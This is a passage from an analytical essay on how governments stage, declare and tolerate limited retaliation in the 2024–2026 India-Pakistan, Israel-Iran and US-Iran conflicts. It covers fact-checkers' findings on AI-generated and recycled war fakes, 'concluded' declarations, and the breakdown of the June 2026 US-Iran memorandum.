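Some of the most successful falsehoods of those four days did not use AI. ISD found that an official Pakistani government account had posted a montage that included a clip from the video game Arma III and drew 2.4 million views. A post saying the port of Karachi was "in ashes" drew 2 million views, and another user's post, which used a plane crash in Philadelphia to illustrate the same claim, drew 2.9 million. At least ten Indian news channels then reported an attack on the port. On 9 May, the port's account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, but the port later blamed the post on a hacker.

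### Downed F-35s and a ruined Tel Aviv

In June 2025 Iranian state media themselves published AI fakes. *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, describes a video that the state-linked Tehran Times posted with the caption "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". The video came from a TikTok account that makes imaginary scenes of destruction. The newspaper left the post up even after Factnameh exposed it and X users added a note. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that another Tehran Times video, presented as showing a missile hitting Tel Aviv, still carried the watermark of Google's video generator Veo. Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, published a similar video but quickly deleted it.

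The most persistent claim was that Iran had shot down several Israeli F-35s, the most advanced fighters in Israel's air force. Israel denied it, and nobody has produced evidence for it. Iranian state television showed a picture of wreckage with a misplaced Star of David, surrounded by undisturbed grass. Factnameh's detection software estimated a 98% chance that the image was AI-generated, though the undisturbed grass is easier to verify than that estimate. In another picture, the jet was far too large for the people standing near it. PressOne.PH, a Philippine site, compared that picture with film of real F-35s on the assembly line and traced it to Facebook groups for military enthusiasts.

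Iranian officials repeated the claim for weeks. State television withdrew it on 10 July, 16 days after the ceasefire took effect, and blamed it on a "Zionist psychological operation". Israel's supporters also used fakes, including a video of Iranians chanting "We Love Israel!"

### How much of the false material was AI?

Fact-checkers who counted false items found that a minority were made with AI and that most of the rest were real footage from another time or place.

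| Who counted | What they counted | Share involving AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel Internet Association | 592 fact-checks on the June 2025 war | About 20% |
| EDMO, June 2025 | 1,502 fact-checks on all topics | 10% |
| EDMO, March 2026 | 1,690 fact-checks on all topics | 20% |
| Al Jundi, 2026 | More than 500 fact-checks on the 2026 war | 20–25% (estimate) |

According to The Jerusalem Post, more than 70% of the items in the Israel Internet Association's *Ballistic Fakes* (2025) were real material taken out of context, such as a 2015 fire drill in China passed off as an attack on Haifa's refineries. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found recycled or misattributed video in 75% of its 32 checks on the same war. For May 2025, Khan and colleagues say recycled footage was the most common type on both sides, but they give no percentages.

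The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) pools the work of more than 30 fact-checking organisations. Its figures cover every subject, including vaccines and elections, so they do not measure AI's share of war fakes. The AI share in these figures doubled between EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) and its *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), but it had already reached 20% in January 2026, before the second war began. The estimate in Al Jundi's *AI Emerges as a Central Player in the Iran War's Information Battlefield* covers only the war and is close to the Israeli figure for 2025.

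These counts probably understate AI's importance in one respect, because they count a video nobody watched the same as one watched by millions. In June 2025 EDMO's members named AI videos of the war as the false content that had spread most widely. The counts also depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine. The Israeli study found that 90% of the AI items served Iran, compared with 72% of all the false items. Iran had more reason to exaggerate, since its missiles were doing less damage than Israel's aircraft.

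### Altered satellite images in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Tehran Times posted two satellite images labelled "An American radar in Qatar", presented as before and after an Iranian drone strike. The post drew more than 950,000 views. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) identified the site as an American naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture was a Google Earth image from February 2025, with every parked vehicle in the same position. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reported that Google's detection tool found the company's hidden watermark in that picture.

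Iran did hit that base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, including to a white dome visible in the fake. Two missiles had also reportedly struck Al Udeid, the Qatari base that the caption seemed to mean. The newspaper had therefore fabricated evidence for a claim that was close to the truth, which gave Americans an easy reason to dismiss the claim.

Few people know what a real satellite image of bomb damage looks like, so small alterations are easy to miss. Some users added fire and smoke to images of Qatar's gas and oil facilities, and one impersonated MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-intelligence company, to make such pictures look professional. Google offered its image generator inside Google Earth but withdrew it after one day, according to articles cited in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026).

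The fakes accompanied inflated official claims. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that four ballistic missiles had hit the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, and that 650 American troops had been killed or wounded in two days. US Central Command replied that the missiles had not come close to the ship and that six Americans had died, Euronews (2026) reported. AI videos of a burning carrier also circulated. One that had been online since March resurfaced in September as footage of a new attack, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026).

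In late August, Donald Trump also posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show American forces bombing Kharg Island, Iran's main oil-export terminal. According to *Trump Shares AI Video* (Walker, 2026), it was unclear whether he thought the video was real.

### Can a fake success replace a real strike?

In principle, a government could satisfy its home audience with pictures of a devastating counterattack while firing little or nothing. The best evidence that pictures can satisfy people comes from Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor. In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, he recalls that Indian officials showed images of their strikes' impact soon after the attack on 7 May. He says this "somehow satisfied Indian audiences", so they felt less need to invent successes. In 2019, by contrast, India had offered no convincing pictures from Balakot.

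This is one editor's impression, and the strikes in those pictures were real. The satisfaction lasted only about a day. By 9 May one Hindi channel was announcing that Indian troops had entered Pakistan, and its anchor added that it would be fun if the navy set fire to Karachi's port. Pakistan had sent drones into India in the meantime, so it is hard to tell whether the audience had tired of the first success or was reacting to a new attack. But imaginary victories can raise expectations, and viewers who believe their army is in Islamabad may wonder why their government agrees to a ceasefire the next day.

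In none of these conflicts did a government clearly publish a fake strike and hold its fire as a result. Iran was launching real missiles while its media posted fake images of destruction. The fakes may have been more useful for ending the fighting. Iranians who believed that their air defences had brought down F-35s had another reason to think that Iran had fought well, and Dar's newspaper page gave Pakistanis similar reassurance five days after their ceasefire. Nobody seems to have measured whether either fake changed public support for ending the fighting. Quek and Koo's Chinese experiment on presenting a retreat as a win comes closest, but it tested verbal claims about a trade war.

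### Fake losses and atrocities

A fake image that pleases the public in one country may enrage the public in another. Khan and colleagues conclude that disinformation in May 2025 pushed decision-makers towards more rigid positions, and ISD warns that false reports can undermine de-escalation. But both studies collected posts and counted views, and neither shows that a leader in Delhi or Islamabad ordered, enlarged or sped up a strike because of a fake. India's and Pakistan's real attacks on each other are enough to explain the escalation.

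A government can usually check a reported loss on its own territory. Pakistani officials could send someone to the Rawalpindi stadium, and Iranian officials could telephone Kharg Island. India's air force would have known that Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh was not a prisoner, even while Pakistani accounts circulated AI pictures of her in custody. The public cannot check so easily, so a leader who knows a report is false may still face a public that believes it. A quick denial may help, but people who distrust the government may take it for a cover-up.

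The reports best suited to provoke revenge in May 2025 were not AI-generated. Several Indian channels, including Aaj Tak and ABP News, reported that terrorists from Pakistan had carried out a suicide bombing at Rajouri, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Indian authorities never confirmed the attack. If viewers had believed the report for long, the government would have had to respond to what they saw as a second massacre in three weeks.

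Fake images also circulate after real atrocities. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's embassy in Austria illustrated the attack with an AI-generated image of a bloodstained backpack, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2026). Any pressure on Iran's leaders to avenge the attack would have come from the deaths, even without the image.

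### When people stop believing real pictures

The effect with the most documented cases is doubt about authentic images and videos. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves at Minab, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) explain in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that it was authentic. EDMO reported that X's chatbot, Grok, when asked about genuine footage of the wrecked school, wrongly replied that it came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. When rumours spread that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead, people dismissed real videos of him as AI.

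Doubt could weaken a public's demand for revenge, because citizens who think the victims are imaginary have little reason to insist on avenging them. Alimardani and Rigot write that in June 2025 many Iranians assumed their government was inventing or inflating the civilian death toll, until they saw the consequences for themselves. Many people online also dismissed a genuine video of a strike that threw cars into the air on a busy Tehran street. But these accounts do not include a survey, and decades of official lying would have made many Iranians sceptical even without AI.

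The nearest experimental evidence concerns political scandals. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and found that a politician could regain some support by falsely calling a damaging story misinformation. This worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The video result is mildly reassuring, but the experiments predate cheap, convincing AI video, and people under bombardment may respond differently from survey respondents judging a politician's embarrassing remarks.

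A first attacker that wants to leave a counterstrike unanswered can use doubt about images to dismiss pictures of real damage. But if the retaliating state's own people assume that launch footage and burning hangars are fake, a small strike may no longer restore its standing. The state may then look for proof that is harder to dismiss, such as wreckage, prisoners or an admission by the enemy, and getting some of that proof requires doing more harm. This is speculation, but easily made fakes could eventually make staged retaliation harder.

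### How quickly can anyone check?

How quickly a fake is exposed depends on what it shows. Investigators can expose a recycled video as soon as someone finds the original. In May 2025, an old photograph of a crashed jet received a Community Note within ten minutes and a post using the Philadelphia plane crash received one within 40, but the Pakistani government's video-game clip went uncorrected for more than 20 hours. Exposing a faked speech, such as the one attributed to Chaudhry, takes hours to a day. Real photographs sharpened with AI are harder to assess. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes how such edits subtly change what a picture seems to show. A detector may correctly find AI in the image, and a hasty reader may then conclude that the event never happened.

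Satellite images can show whether a large building is standing, a runway has a crater or a dome is missing, but not who died. They may miss aircraft destroyed inside a hangar or computers ruined inside an intact building, which makes it harder to check claims such as Iran's that it hit an Oracle data centre in 2026. They also take time. The images that contradicted India's account of Balakot were taken six days after the raid, and the public did not learn of the missing dome at Al Udeid for more than two weeks.

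In 2026 Planet Labs, the largest commercial satellite imaging operator, imposed a two-week blackout on detailed images of the Middle East, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Economist. DW explains that companies restricted access so that armed forces could not use their images for targeting. The restriction may have protected people on the ground, but it also removed the images that would most easily have exposed fake ones.

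Governments with their own satellites and soldiers at the struck base do not have to wait for this. Everyone else usually learns the truth after the important decisions have been made, as happened in May and June 2025.

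## Can a government end an exchange by declaring it over?

A government that wants to stop before anyone has checked the damage can announce that its response is complete. This is easy to do, but the fighting doesn't always stop afterward and sometimes continues for days.

| Speaker | Wording | Condition | Timing | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, January 2020 | Iran "took & concluded proportionate measures in self-defense" | Iran would defend itself against any aggression | Within hours of the strike on al-Asad | The United States did not strike back |
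| Iran's UN mission, April 2024 | The matter "can be deemed concluded" | A much more severe response if Israel made "another mistake" | While Iranian weapons were still in the air | One small Israeli strike, which Iran let pass |
| India's government, 7 May 2025 | Its strikes were "focused, measured and non-escalatory" | A "suitable response" to any attack on Indian military targets | The same night as its strikes | Three more days of fighting |
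| Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, 24 June 2025 | "No intention to continue our response" after 4 a.m. | Israel had to stop by 4 a.m. Tehran time | Hours after the strike on Al Udeid | More firing that morning, then a ceasefire of eight months |

India's statement fits least well because it never called the matter closed, so Pakistan had to infer from "non-escalatory" that no more strikes were coming. The four cases show what leaders try to achieve with such statements, but they cannot show that the wording decided the outcomes, which mediators, damage and fear of a wider war also influenced.

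### How a free statement can change what the enemy does

A government can easily make a statement it doesn't mean, so it is not obvious why an enemy should pay attention. Thomas Schelling gave one answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose the booth mainly because they expected the other person to think of it too. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, and argued that enemies use focal points to limit wars. For example, two armies can both recognise a rule of "no gas", but a rule of "a little gas" leaves them guessing how much is allowed.

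Two governments that both want to stop could do so after this strike, after the next one or when the damage is roughly equal, and neither knows which the other has in mind. When one government declares the exchange over, it picks out one moment for both to stop.

A simple game shows why that can be enough. Suppose that each government gets the following payoffs, which are invented:

| | Enemy stops | Enemy fires |
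| --- | --- | --- |
| Government stops | 4 | −6 |
| Government fires | 3 | −2 |

If the government thinks the enemy will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 4p − 6(1 − p) on average and firing is worth 3p − 2(1 − p). Stopping is better only if p is above 0.8. Both governments would like the exchange to end, but if each thinks the other is 60% likely to stop, both will fire. An announcement that raises both estimates to 90% ends the exchange without changing the payoffs.

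Now suppose a government would gain 5 rather than 3 by firing the last shot at an enemy that has stopped, perhaps because hardliners at home insist on it. Firing is then better whatever the enemy does, so no announcement can help end the exchange.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a further difficulty in 1990. Even with the original payoffs, a government that plans to fire wants its enemy to stop, because it then gets 3 instead of −2. It would therefore announce an end to the exchange just as a government that plans to stop would, so the enemy can't infer its plans from the announcement. Gary Charness (2000) tested this idea in laboratory games and found that messages helped players coordinate anyway, but the players were risking only small sums. A government under attack would want better evidence, and a small strike with advance warning provides some. The attacker can then use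 the declaration to explain how it means the strike to be interpreted.

Leaders also use these declarations at home. "Concluded" suggests that the armed forces stopped because they had finished the job. After his 4 a.m. deadline, Araghchi thanked Iran's forces for punishing Israel "until the very last minute". Iranian hardliners could take pride in that, and Israel could understand that the missiles were supposed to stop.

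A declaration can also shift the blame to whoever fires next. Zarif and the UN mission both cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence and requires states to report its use to the Security Council. If Iran has finished defending itself, its enemy's next strike looks like new aggression. Even if foreign governments don't accept the legal argument, a leader whose allies are urging restraint will find it harder to justify attacking a country that has publicly stopped.

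### Why there is usually an "if"

If a leader promised unconditionally to stop, the enemy would think it could strike again without being hit back, and the promise would look like surrender to people at home. A conditional promise lets him stop while still threatening to retaliate, and he can later resume fighting without breaking his word.

The condition attached to such a declaration has to be clear enough to deter the enemy, but a vague one gives the government more freedom. Iran's UN mission did not define "another mistake", so Iran could treat Israel's small strike as too trivial to answer. Araghchi's condition was a specific time, which was much easier to check. India threatened to respond to any attack on its armed forces, so Pakistan had no obvious way to retaliate that India had said it would tolerate.

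### When to say it

In April 2024, Iran's UN mission declared the matter closed before most of the missiles had arrived. Nobody yet knew how the attack would turn out, so the statement could not have been an excuse for failure. Israel and the United States could also take it into account before deciding how to respond. The risk was that a missile might then kill dozens of people. A government that waits will know more about the damage, but its enemy may already have ordered a reply, or may suspect that it is stopping because the attack failed.

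It also matters whether both sides have already struck. Iran made its declarations in 2020 and 2024 after answering an attack, when each side had struck once. India made its statement just after its own strikes on Pakistan. Indians thought those strikes had evened the score after the Pahalgam attack, but to Pakistanis, India was proposing to stop when only India had struck.

A government that declares an exchange over cannot assume that the declaration has worked. After Iran's missiles hit al-Asad, Zarif could announce that Iran had finished, but he could not assure Iran's own forces that the Americans had too. Hours after the strike, on the morning of 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew expecting an American attack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

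### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Iran tried several times between June and September 2026 to end their fighting, and they did much more than issue one-sided statements. They had been at war since 28 February, and both sides repeatedly broke the ceasefire they had agreed in early April. In early June, American forces struck Iranian air defences and radars. Raufoglu reports in *Limited Strikes, Larger Signal* that senior American officials and regional experts saw the strikes as a limited warning rather than the start of a new campaign.

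In mid-June the two governments signed a 14-point interim memorandum. Xinhua's *U.S. officials release full text of U.S.-Iran MoU* (2026) quotes the American version, which declared an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts". The two sides would negotiate a final agreement within 60 days and avoid escalation in the meantime. The United States would lift its naval blockade and add no new sanctions or forces. This was a joint declaration of conclusion, and unlike the four in the table, it came with substantive concessions.

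The weakest part of the agreement concerned the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed during the war. In peacetime about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas exports pass through it. CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* reports that Iran was to make arrangements "using its best efforts", which leaves plenty of room to dispute whether Iran has complied. Iran's official news agency published its own version, in which Iran would provide safe passage free of charge for only 60 days, according to Global Times' *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026). This suggests that Iran expected to control the strait after that and perhaps charge for its use.

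### Eight days, then nine

The first serious breach came about eight days later. On 25 June a drone hit the Ever Lovely, a Singapore-flagged container ship, as it left the strait along the Omani coast. Nobody on board was hurt. It was the first ship struck since the 60-day ceasefire began, according to *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (D'Urso, 2026).

The United States blamed Iran and on 26 June attacked Iranian missile and drone stores and coastal radars. The Revolutionary Guards said they had struck American sites in the Gulf in return, and Bahrain reported several Iranian drones. The Guards then warned that "if the aggression is repeated, our response will be broader", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Iran says US violated peace deal, as both sides trade fire* (2026). Iranian media also played down the damage, reporting that the port of Sirik, where a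 projectile had reportedly hit a pier, was operating normally.

On 28 June an American official said that Iran and the United States would "stand down for now" and that "vessels can move freely", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). The words "for now" committed both sides to very little, and "vessels can move freely" was already the American position on the question that had started the fighting.

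The halt lasted nine days. On 7 July three commercial ships were attacked in the strait, and the United States responded with what it called "powerful strikes" (Ya Libnan, *US ceasefire with Iran is over says Trump*, 2026) and withdrew a waiver that had let Iran sell oil. The next day, at a NATO summit in Ankara, Donald Trump said of the ceasefire, "I think it's over." He still allowed talks to continue, according to Gambrell's *Trump says after launching new strikes on Iran that ceasefire ‘over’* (2026).

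A leader can end a truce alone by declaring it over, but ending a war that way requires the enemy's cooperation. American forces hit 90 targets in one night, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). In earlier flare-ups, Iran hit shipping, the United States made limited strikes, and Iran attacked America's Gulf allies. This time the United States struck for a second consecutive night and called its strikes "offensive", and Iran attacked Jordan.

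Morning Star's *Trump declares Iran ceasefire over after overnight bombings* quotes another of Trump's complaints. He said the Iranians would make a deal, then go outside and tell the press, "We never even talked about it." Trump took the denials as bad faith. If his account is accurate, Iranian officials may have been protecting themselves from hardliners at home, much as India protected itself in 2025 by denying that it had agreed to wider talks.

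### The August truce

American forces bombed Iran 13 nights in a row in July, according to China Daily's *Tehran responds with tit-for-tat strikes to Washington's attack* (2026). The last American strike of the month came on 29 July, in response to what Washington called an attempted surprise assault on its forces. A pause of about a month followed.

Reporters disagreed about what to call the pause in fighting. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) used the word "truce", while AsiaOne's *US and Iran exchange attacks as lull in war appears over* (2026) described a stalemate in which both sides largely held fire but showed no interest in talks. Iran's economy and conventional forces were badly weakened, and the US Army had used up much of its stock of long-range precision missiles. The Trump administration had turned to what it called "economic warfare", according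 to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran, US trade fire in first exchange for a month*.

The August pause lasted longer than the calm after either the memorandum or the June halt. This suggests that exhaustion restrained the two sides more than their promises did, although one comparison is weak evidence.

On 30 August the United States struck rocket launchers on Larak, a small Iranian island in the strait. The next day Iran fired ballistic missiles at two air bases in Jordan used by American forces and claimed "heavy damage". Jordan's army said it had intercepted eight missiles. A larger exchange followed on 1 and 2 September. The Guards claimed to have killed many American troops in Jordan, but American officials said initial assessments showed no casualties.

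### What each side said its strikes were for

Washington's reason for its strikes on 1 September was Iranian attacks on shipping, according to Geo News' *US and Iran exchange attacks as lull in war appears over* (2026). The two governments' explanations for all four exchanges were similar in one respect:

| Exchange (2026) | The American explanation | The Iranian explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
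| 26–27 June | A response to an attack on a cargo ship that "clearly violated the ceasefire" | A response to American strikes that were "a blatant violation" of the deal |
| 7–8 July | A response to attacks on three commercial ships | A response to American strikes, which Iran called a breach of the ceasefire |
| 30–31 August | To stop Iran laying more sea mines | A "legitimate act of self-defense" after the attack on Larak |
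| 1–2 September | A response to attacks on shipping | A response to the new American strikes |

In almost every case, each government said it was responding to the other. Washington dated the start of an exchange from an attack on a ship, while Tehran dated it from when American weapons hit Iran. Declaring an exchange over shifts blame to whoever fires next, but only if both sides agree on which acts count as firing.

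The disagreement also made their conditions for holding back hard to reconcile. The Guards had promised a broader response if American aggression was repeated, and the United States had shown that it would strike Iran if ships came under attack. After the next attack on a ship, each government could resume fighting and claim that it was only doing what it had said it would.

The American explanation for the Larak strike was different because it concerned future mines. To prevent such a strike, Iran had to leave American forces alone and also convince Washington that it would lay no more mines.

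### Why the pauses kept breaking

The United States held that ships had a right to pass freely, but Iran insisted that they needed its permission, and some ships used a route Iran had not authorised. The phrase "best efforts" in the memorandum obscured this disagreement, which may have been the only way to get both governments to sign. Vague wording can let two leaders claim success at home, as the leaders of India and Pakistan did, but here sailors had to decide every day whose rules to follow.

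Every voyage through the strait could therefore set off a new exchange. In January 2020, by contrast, the quarrel was mainly about one killing, which had already happened when Iran retaliated. Mines are even harder to stop by announcement than ships, because a mine can sink a ship months after it is laid, whatever the two governments have agreed in the meantime. Iran had reportedly lost track of some of its mines by April. In late August, the United States declared that it had finished clearing the strait, and within days Iranian state television reported that a supertanker had hit two mines there.

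Leaders may also be unable to control everyone who can restart the fighting. But none of the reports on the attacks on ships shows that anyone disobeyed orders, although Khamenei's death in the first strikes of the war makes it easy to suspect that Revolutionary Guard commanders acted alone. H. A. Hellyer of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, told The Straits Times in June that Iran was likely to continue "calibrated, low-level coercive activity" in the strait. He thought slow talks and controlled pressure could favor Iran, while the approaching midterm elections gave Washington a reason to hurry. If he was right, Iran resembled the government in the game that gains more by firing than by letting both sides stop.

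The evidence that a government's partners can keep an exchange going is stronger. The American–Iranian memorandum promised an end to the fighting in Lebanon between Israel and Hezbollah, an armed group allied with Iran. Netanyahu insisted that Israeli troops would stay in southern Lebanon. Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, rejected a separate agreement between Israel and Lebanon as a surrender and demanded the end to the fighting that the memorandum had promised. On 27 June, while Iran and the United States were exchanging fire, Israel carried out an airstrike in southern Lebanon. The mediators had met the same problem in April, when Pakistan and Iran said the ceasefire covered Lebanon, but Israel and the United States said it did not.

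The American government also sent conflicting messages. Arab News' *US military completes latest strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that on 2 September the military announced that its latest strikes were complete, while Trump promised more in answer to Iran's retaliation. After hearing Trump, an Iranian planner would have been foolish to rely on the military's announcement.

Deaths made it harder for Iran to stop, because a government can call a matter closed much more easily after losing some radars than after losing civilians. The Iranian Red Crescent reported that an attack near Sirik during the September exchange had killed five people at a wedding and wounded 50. Iran's foreign ministry blamed the United States and promised to respond "with firmness".

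In November, after his party did badly in the midterms, Trump said that renewed American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks, according to Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. Iran could meet the conditions in the earlier declarations just by not attacking, but to meet this one it has to negotiate to Trump's satisfaction. By early December the talks had stalled, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

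## When does the first attacker let the counterblow stand?

A retaliating state can fire a nearly harmless salvo and announce that it has finished, but the first attacker decides whether the exchange goes on. It can ignore the counterblow or play it down, as Trump did when he dismissed the concussions at al-Asad as headaches. It can thank the retaliating state, as he did in June 2025. It can also answer on a small scale, perhaps without admitting it, or hit harder.

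The gentler options all have drawbacks. A leader who says nothing leaves his opponents at home to describe the attack to the public. If he mocks it as a failure, he reassures his own people but may goad the retaliating state into a more serious attempt. If he answers in secret, he cannot boast about it to the people who wanted revenge.

Governments often let attacks pass. Koh (2016), in *States’ Responding Behavior in Conflict*, classified 512 disputes between pairs of states from 1993 to 2001. In 232 of them the state that started the dispute used force, and in 125 of those, just over half, the other state did not use force in return. The figures are rough because the data record only each state's most hostile action in a dispute, not the order of events.

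In one of Koh's main cases, North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane in April 1969, killing all 31 people on board. President Richard Nixon ordered no retaliation and resumed the flights. According to declassified documents, he and his advisers thought political instability inside North Korea had led to the attack. Koh also ran a laboratory bargaining game, in which players punished a hostile move less severely if they believed the other player's internal difficulties had caused it. If leaders reason the same way, a first attacker that recognises a counterblow as a show for the home audience has some reason to let it pass.

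### Israel and Iran, 1–19 April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed an Iranian consular building beside the embassy in Damascus. The strike killed three Revolutionary Guards generals and four other officers, according to *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel*, from the United States Institute of Peace's Iran Primer. The officers had been meeting Palestinian militia leaders to discuss the war in Gaza.

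Iran then signalled for nearly a week that it would retaliate, as The Christian Science Monitor's *In words and deeds, US seeks Israeli restraint after Iran’s attack* reported. On the night of 13–14 April it launched 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. Its militia allies in Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen also fired weapons. American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped Israel stop them, and the Americans alone destroyed more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles.

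The attack killed nobody, and Israel announced that the defenders had stopped 99% of what Iran fired. The real figure was probably a little lower. The Iran Primer counts four ballistic missiles that hit Nevatim air base, while Krzyzaniak (2024), in *Iran’s Missile Attack Against Israel*, counts about nine that did minor damage to two bases. If nine of the roughly 320 weapons hit, about 97% failed to get through, including about 93% of the ballistic missiles, which were the most dangerous.

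While the weapons were in the air, Iran privately told Washington that it planned nothing further, and its UN mission publicly called the matter concluded. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that President Joe Biden told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, by phone that the United States would not support a counterattack, and advised him to "take the win". In a later New York Times account, Netanyahu argued that he had to retaliate to avoid looking weak. Biden replied that if Israel launched a big attack, "you're on your own", according to Middle East Eye's *Biden told Netanyahu ‘you’re on your own’ if Israel attacked Iran*. This was a serious threat because Israel had just relied on American pilots and ships to help protect it.

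Not everyone in Israel saw the outcome as a win. Gerald Steinberg, founder of the Israeli group NGO Monitor, objected that "9 million Israelis spent the night being terrorized" (quoted in JNS's *Biden reportedly tells Netanyahu Israel should see self-defense as ‘win’*). Western governments tried to mollify Israel by tightening sanctions on Iran. Netanyahu could present these as punishment Iran was already suffering, much as the president in Lin-Greenberg's experiment could offer sanctions in place of war.

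Israel's war cabinet had reportedly considered bombing Iranian nuclear sites, but shelved its most severe plans after Biden's call. In the early hours of 19 April, Israeli jets fired three missiles at a radar protecting the Natanz nuclear facility, one of Iran's most important, according to an American official cited in The Iran Primer's *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran*. Satellite images later showed damage to the radar of a Russian-built S-300 air-defence system at an air base in Isfahan province. Israel did not hit the nuclear facility, but the strike showed that it could get past the facility's defences.

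Iranian officials described a much smaller incident. They said air defences had shot down three small drones and there was no damage. The foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, compared the drones to children's toys and said nobody had established a link to Israel, Firstpost reported. Iranian media blamed "infiltrators". A senior official told Reuters, in *Tehran plays down reported Israeli attacks, signals no retaliation*, that Iran had received no "external attack" and had no plans to respond. Iran had reopened its airports by morning.

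### How Israel's silence helped Iran to deny the strike

Iran could tell this story because the Israeli government did not publicly contradict it. Israeli officials were under a gag order, and Israeli newspapers quoted foreign reports instead of their own government. The White House usually commented on developments in the conflict but declined to comment on this one.

Five days earlier, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Hossein Salami, had promised that Iran would retaliate for every Israeli attack. If Israel had announced the strike, Iran would have had to fire again or publicly break that promise. The promise did not cover attacks by unidentified infiltrators. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli specialist on Iran, said at the time that an Israeli claim of responsibility would make it harder, though not impossible, for Iran to hold back (quoted in Informed Comment, 2024).

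American leaders protected Moscow's secret as well as their own when they concealed the clashes with Soviet pilots over Korea that Carson describes. The two governments had never agreed to do this. Israel and Iran cooperated tacitly in much the same way in April 2024, but much less was secret. American officials told reporters within hours that Israel had fired missiles. Itamar Ben Gvir, Israel's far-right national security minister, posted a single Hebrew word that translates as "weak" or "feeble", which made little sense unless Israel was responsible. The opposition leader, Yair Lapid, accused him of shaming Israel "from Tehran to Washington".

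Iran kept to its denial anyway. Its leaders could evidently tolerate some Iranians knowing about the strike, as long as Israel didn't officially claim it and force them to respond. They must also have already wanted to stop, since a government looking for a reason to retaliate could have quoted Ben Gvir. Israel's silence made restraint easier for Iran, but it probably would not have restrained a government determined to fight.

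### Iran and Pakistan, 16–19 January 2024

Three months earlier, Iran had been the first attacker in an exchange that ended peacefully with almost no secrecy. On 16 January 2024 it fired missiles and drones into Pakistan's Balochistan province, saying its target was Jaish al-Adl, a militant group that attacks Iranian security forces. Pakistan said the strike had killed two children and injured three others, and condemned an "unprovoked violation" of its airspace, according to JURIST's *Pakistan condemns Iran military attack that killed two civilians*. Pakistan recalled its ambassador and said it reserved the right to respond.

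Early on 18 January, Pakistan struck the Iranian province of Sistan-Baluchestan, just across the border. Janes (2024) reported that Pakistan said it had targeted hideouts of the Balochistan Liberation Army and the Balochistan Liberation Front, separatist groups that fight the Pakistani government.

Pakistan claimed the attack at once and gave it a name Iranians would understand, since "marg bar" is Persian for "death to". But *Operation Marg Bar Sarmachar* (2024), the announcement by Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, directs the phrase at the "Sarmachars", as the separatist fighters call themselves. The ministry also professed full respect for Iran's sovereignty and called Iran "a brotherly country".

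Iran said the Pakistani strike had killed nine people, four of them children, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan and Iran blame mineral-rich warlords for missile strikes*. By the two governments' counts, the counterblow was deadlier than the attack that provoked it, yet Iran let it stand. A provincial official said all the dead were Pakistani citizens, RFE/RL reported. Iran's Foreign Ministry condemned the attack on "non-Iranian villagers" as "unbalanced and unacceptable", then reaffirmed its policy of brotherhood with Pakistan.

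Iran's leaders had no dead citizens to avenge because the victims were "non-Iranian". Pakistan called the people it had killed terrorists. Both governments had also said they were attacking militants whom the other had failed to control, so Iran could not easily call Pakistan's strike illegitimate without condemning its own. The people harmed lived along the border, and neither government was under much pressure to avenge them.

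The Iranian and Pakistani foreign ministers spoke on 19 January. Three days later, in a joint statement published by Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries announced that both ambassadors could return by 26 January and that Iran's foreign minister would visit Pakistan on the 29th. Pakistan's ambassador was back in Tehran by the 26th and wrote that the two countries should "turn a new leaf", according to China Daily (2024).

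Pakistan's leaders openly acknowledged their strike on Iran, so they could present it to their people as revenge, while Israel stayed silent about its own strike and had to rely on leaks. Openness would have been much riskier for Israel, because Iran's leaders had spent decades promising to resist it and could not have publicly excused an Israeli attack. They could still call Pakistan a brother after being hit.

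### How much difference does one death make?

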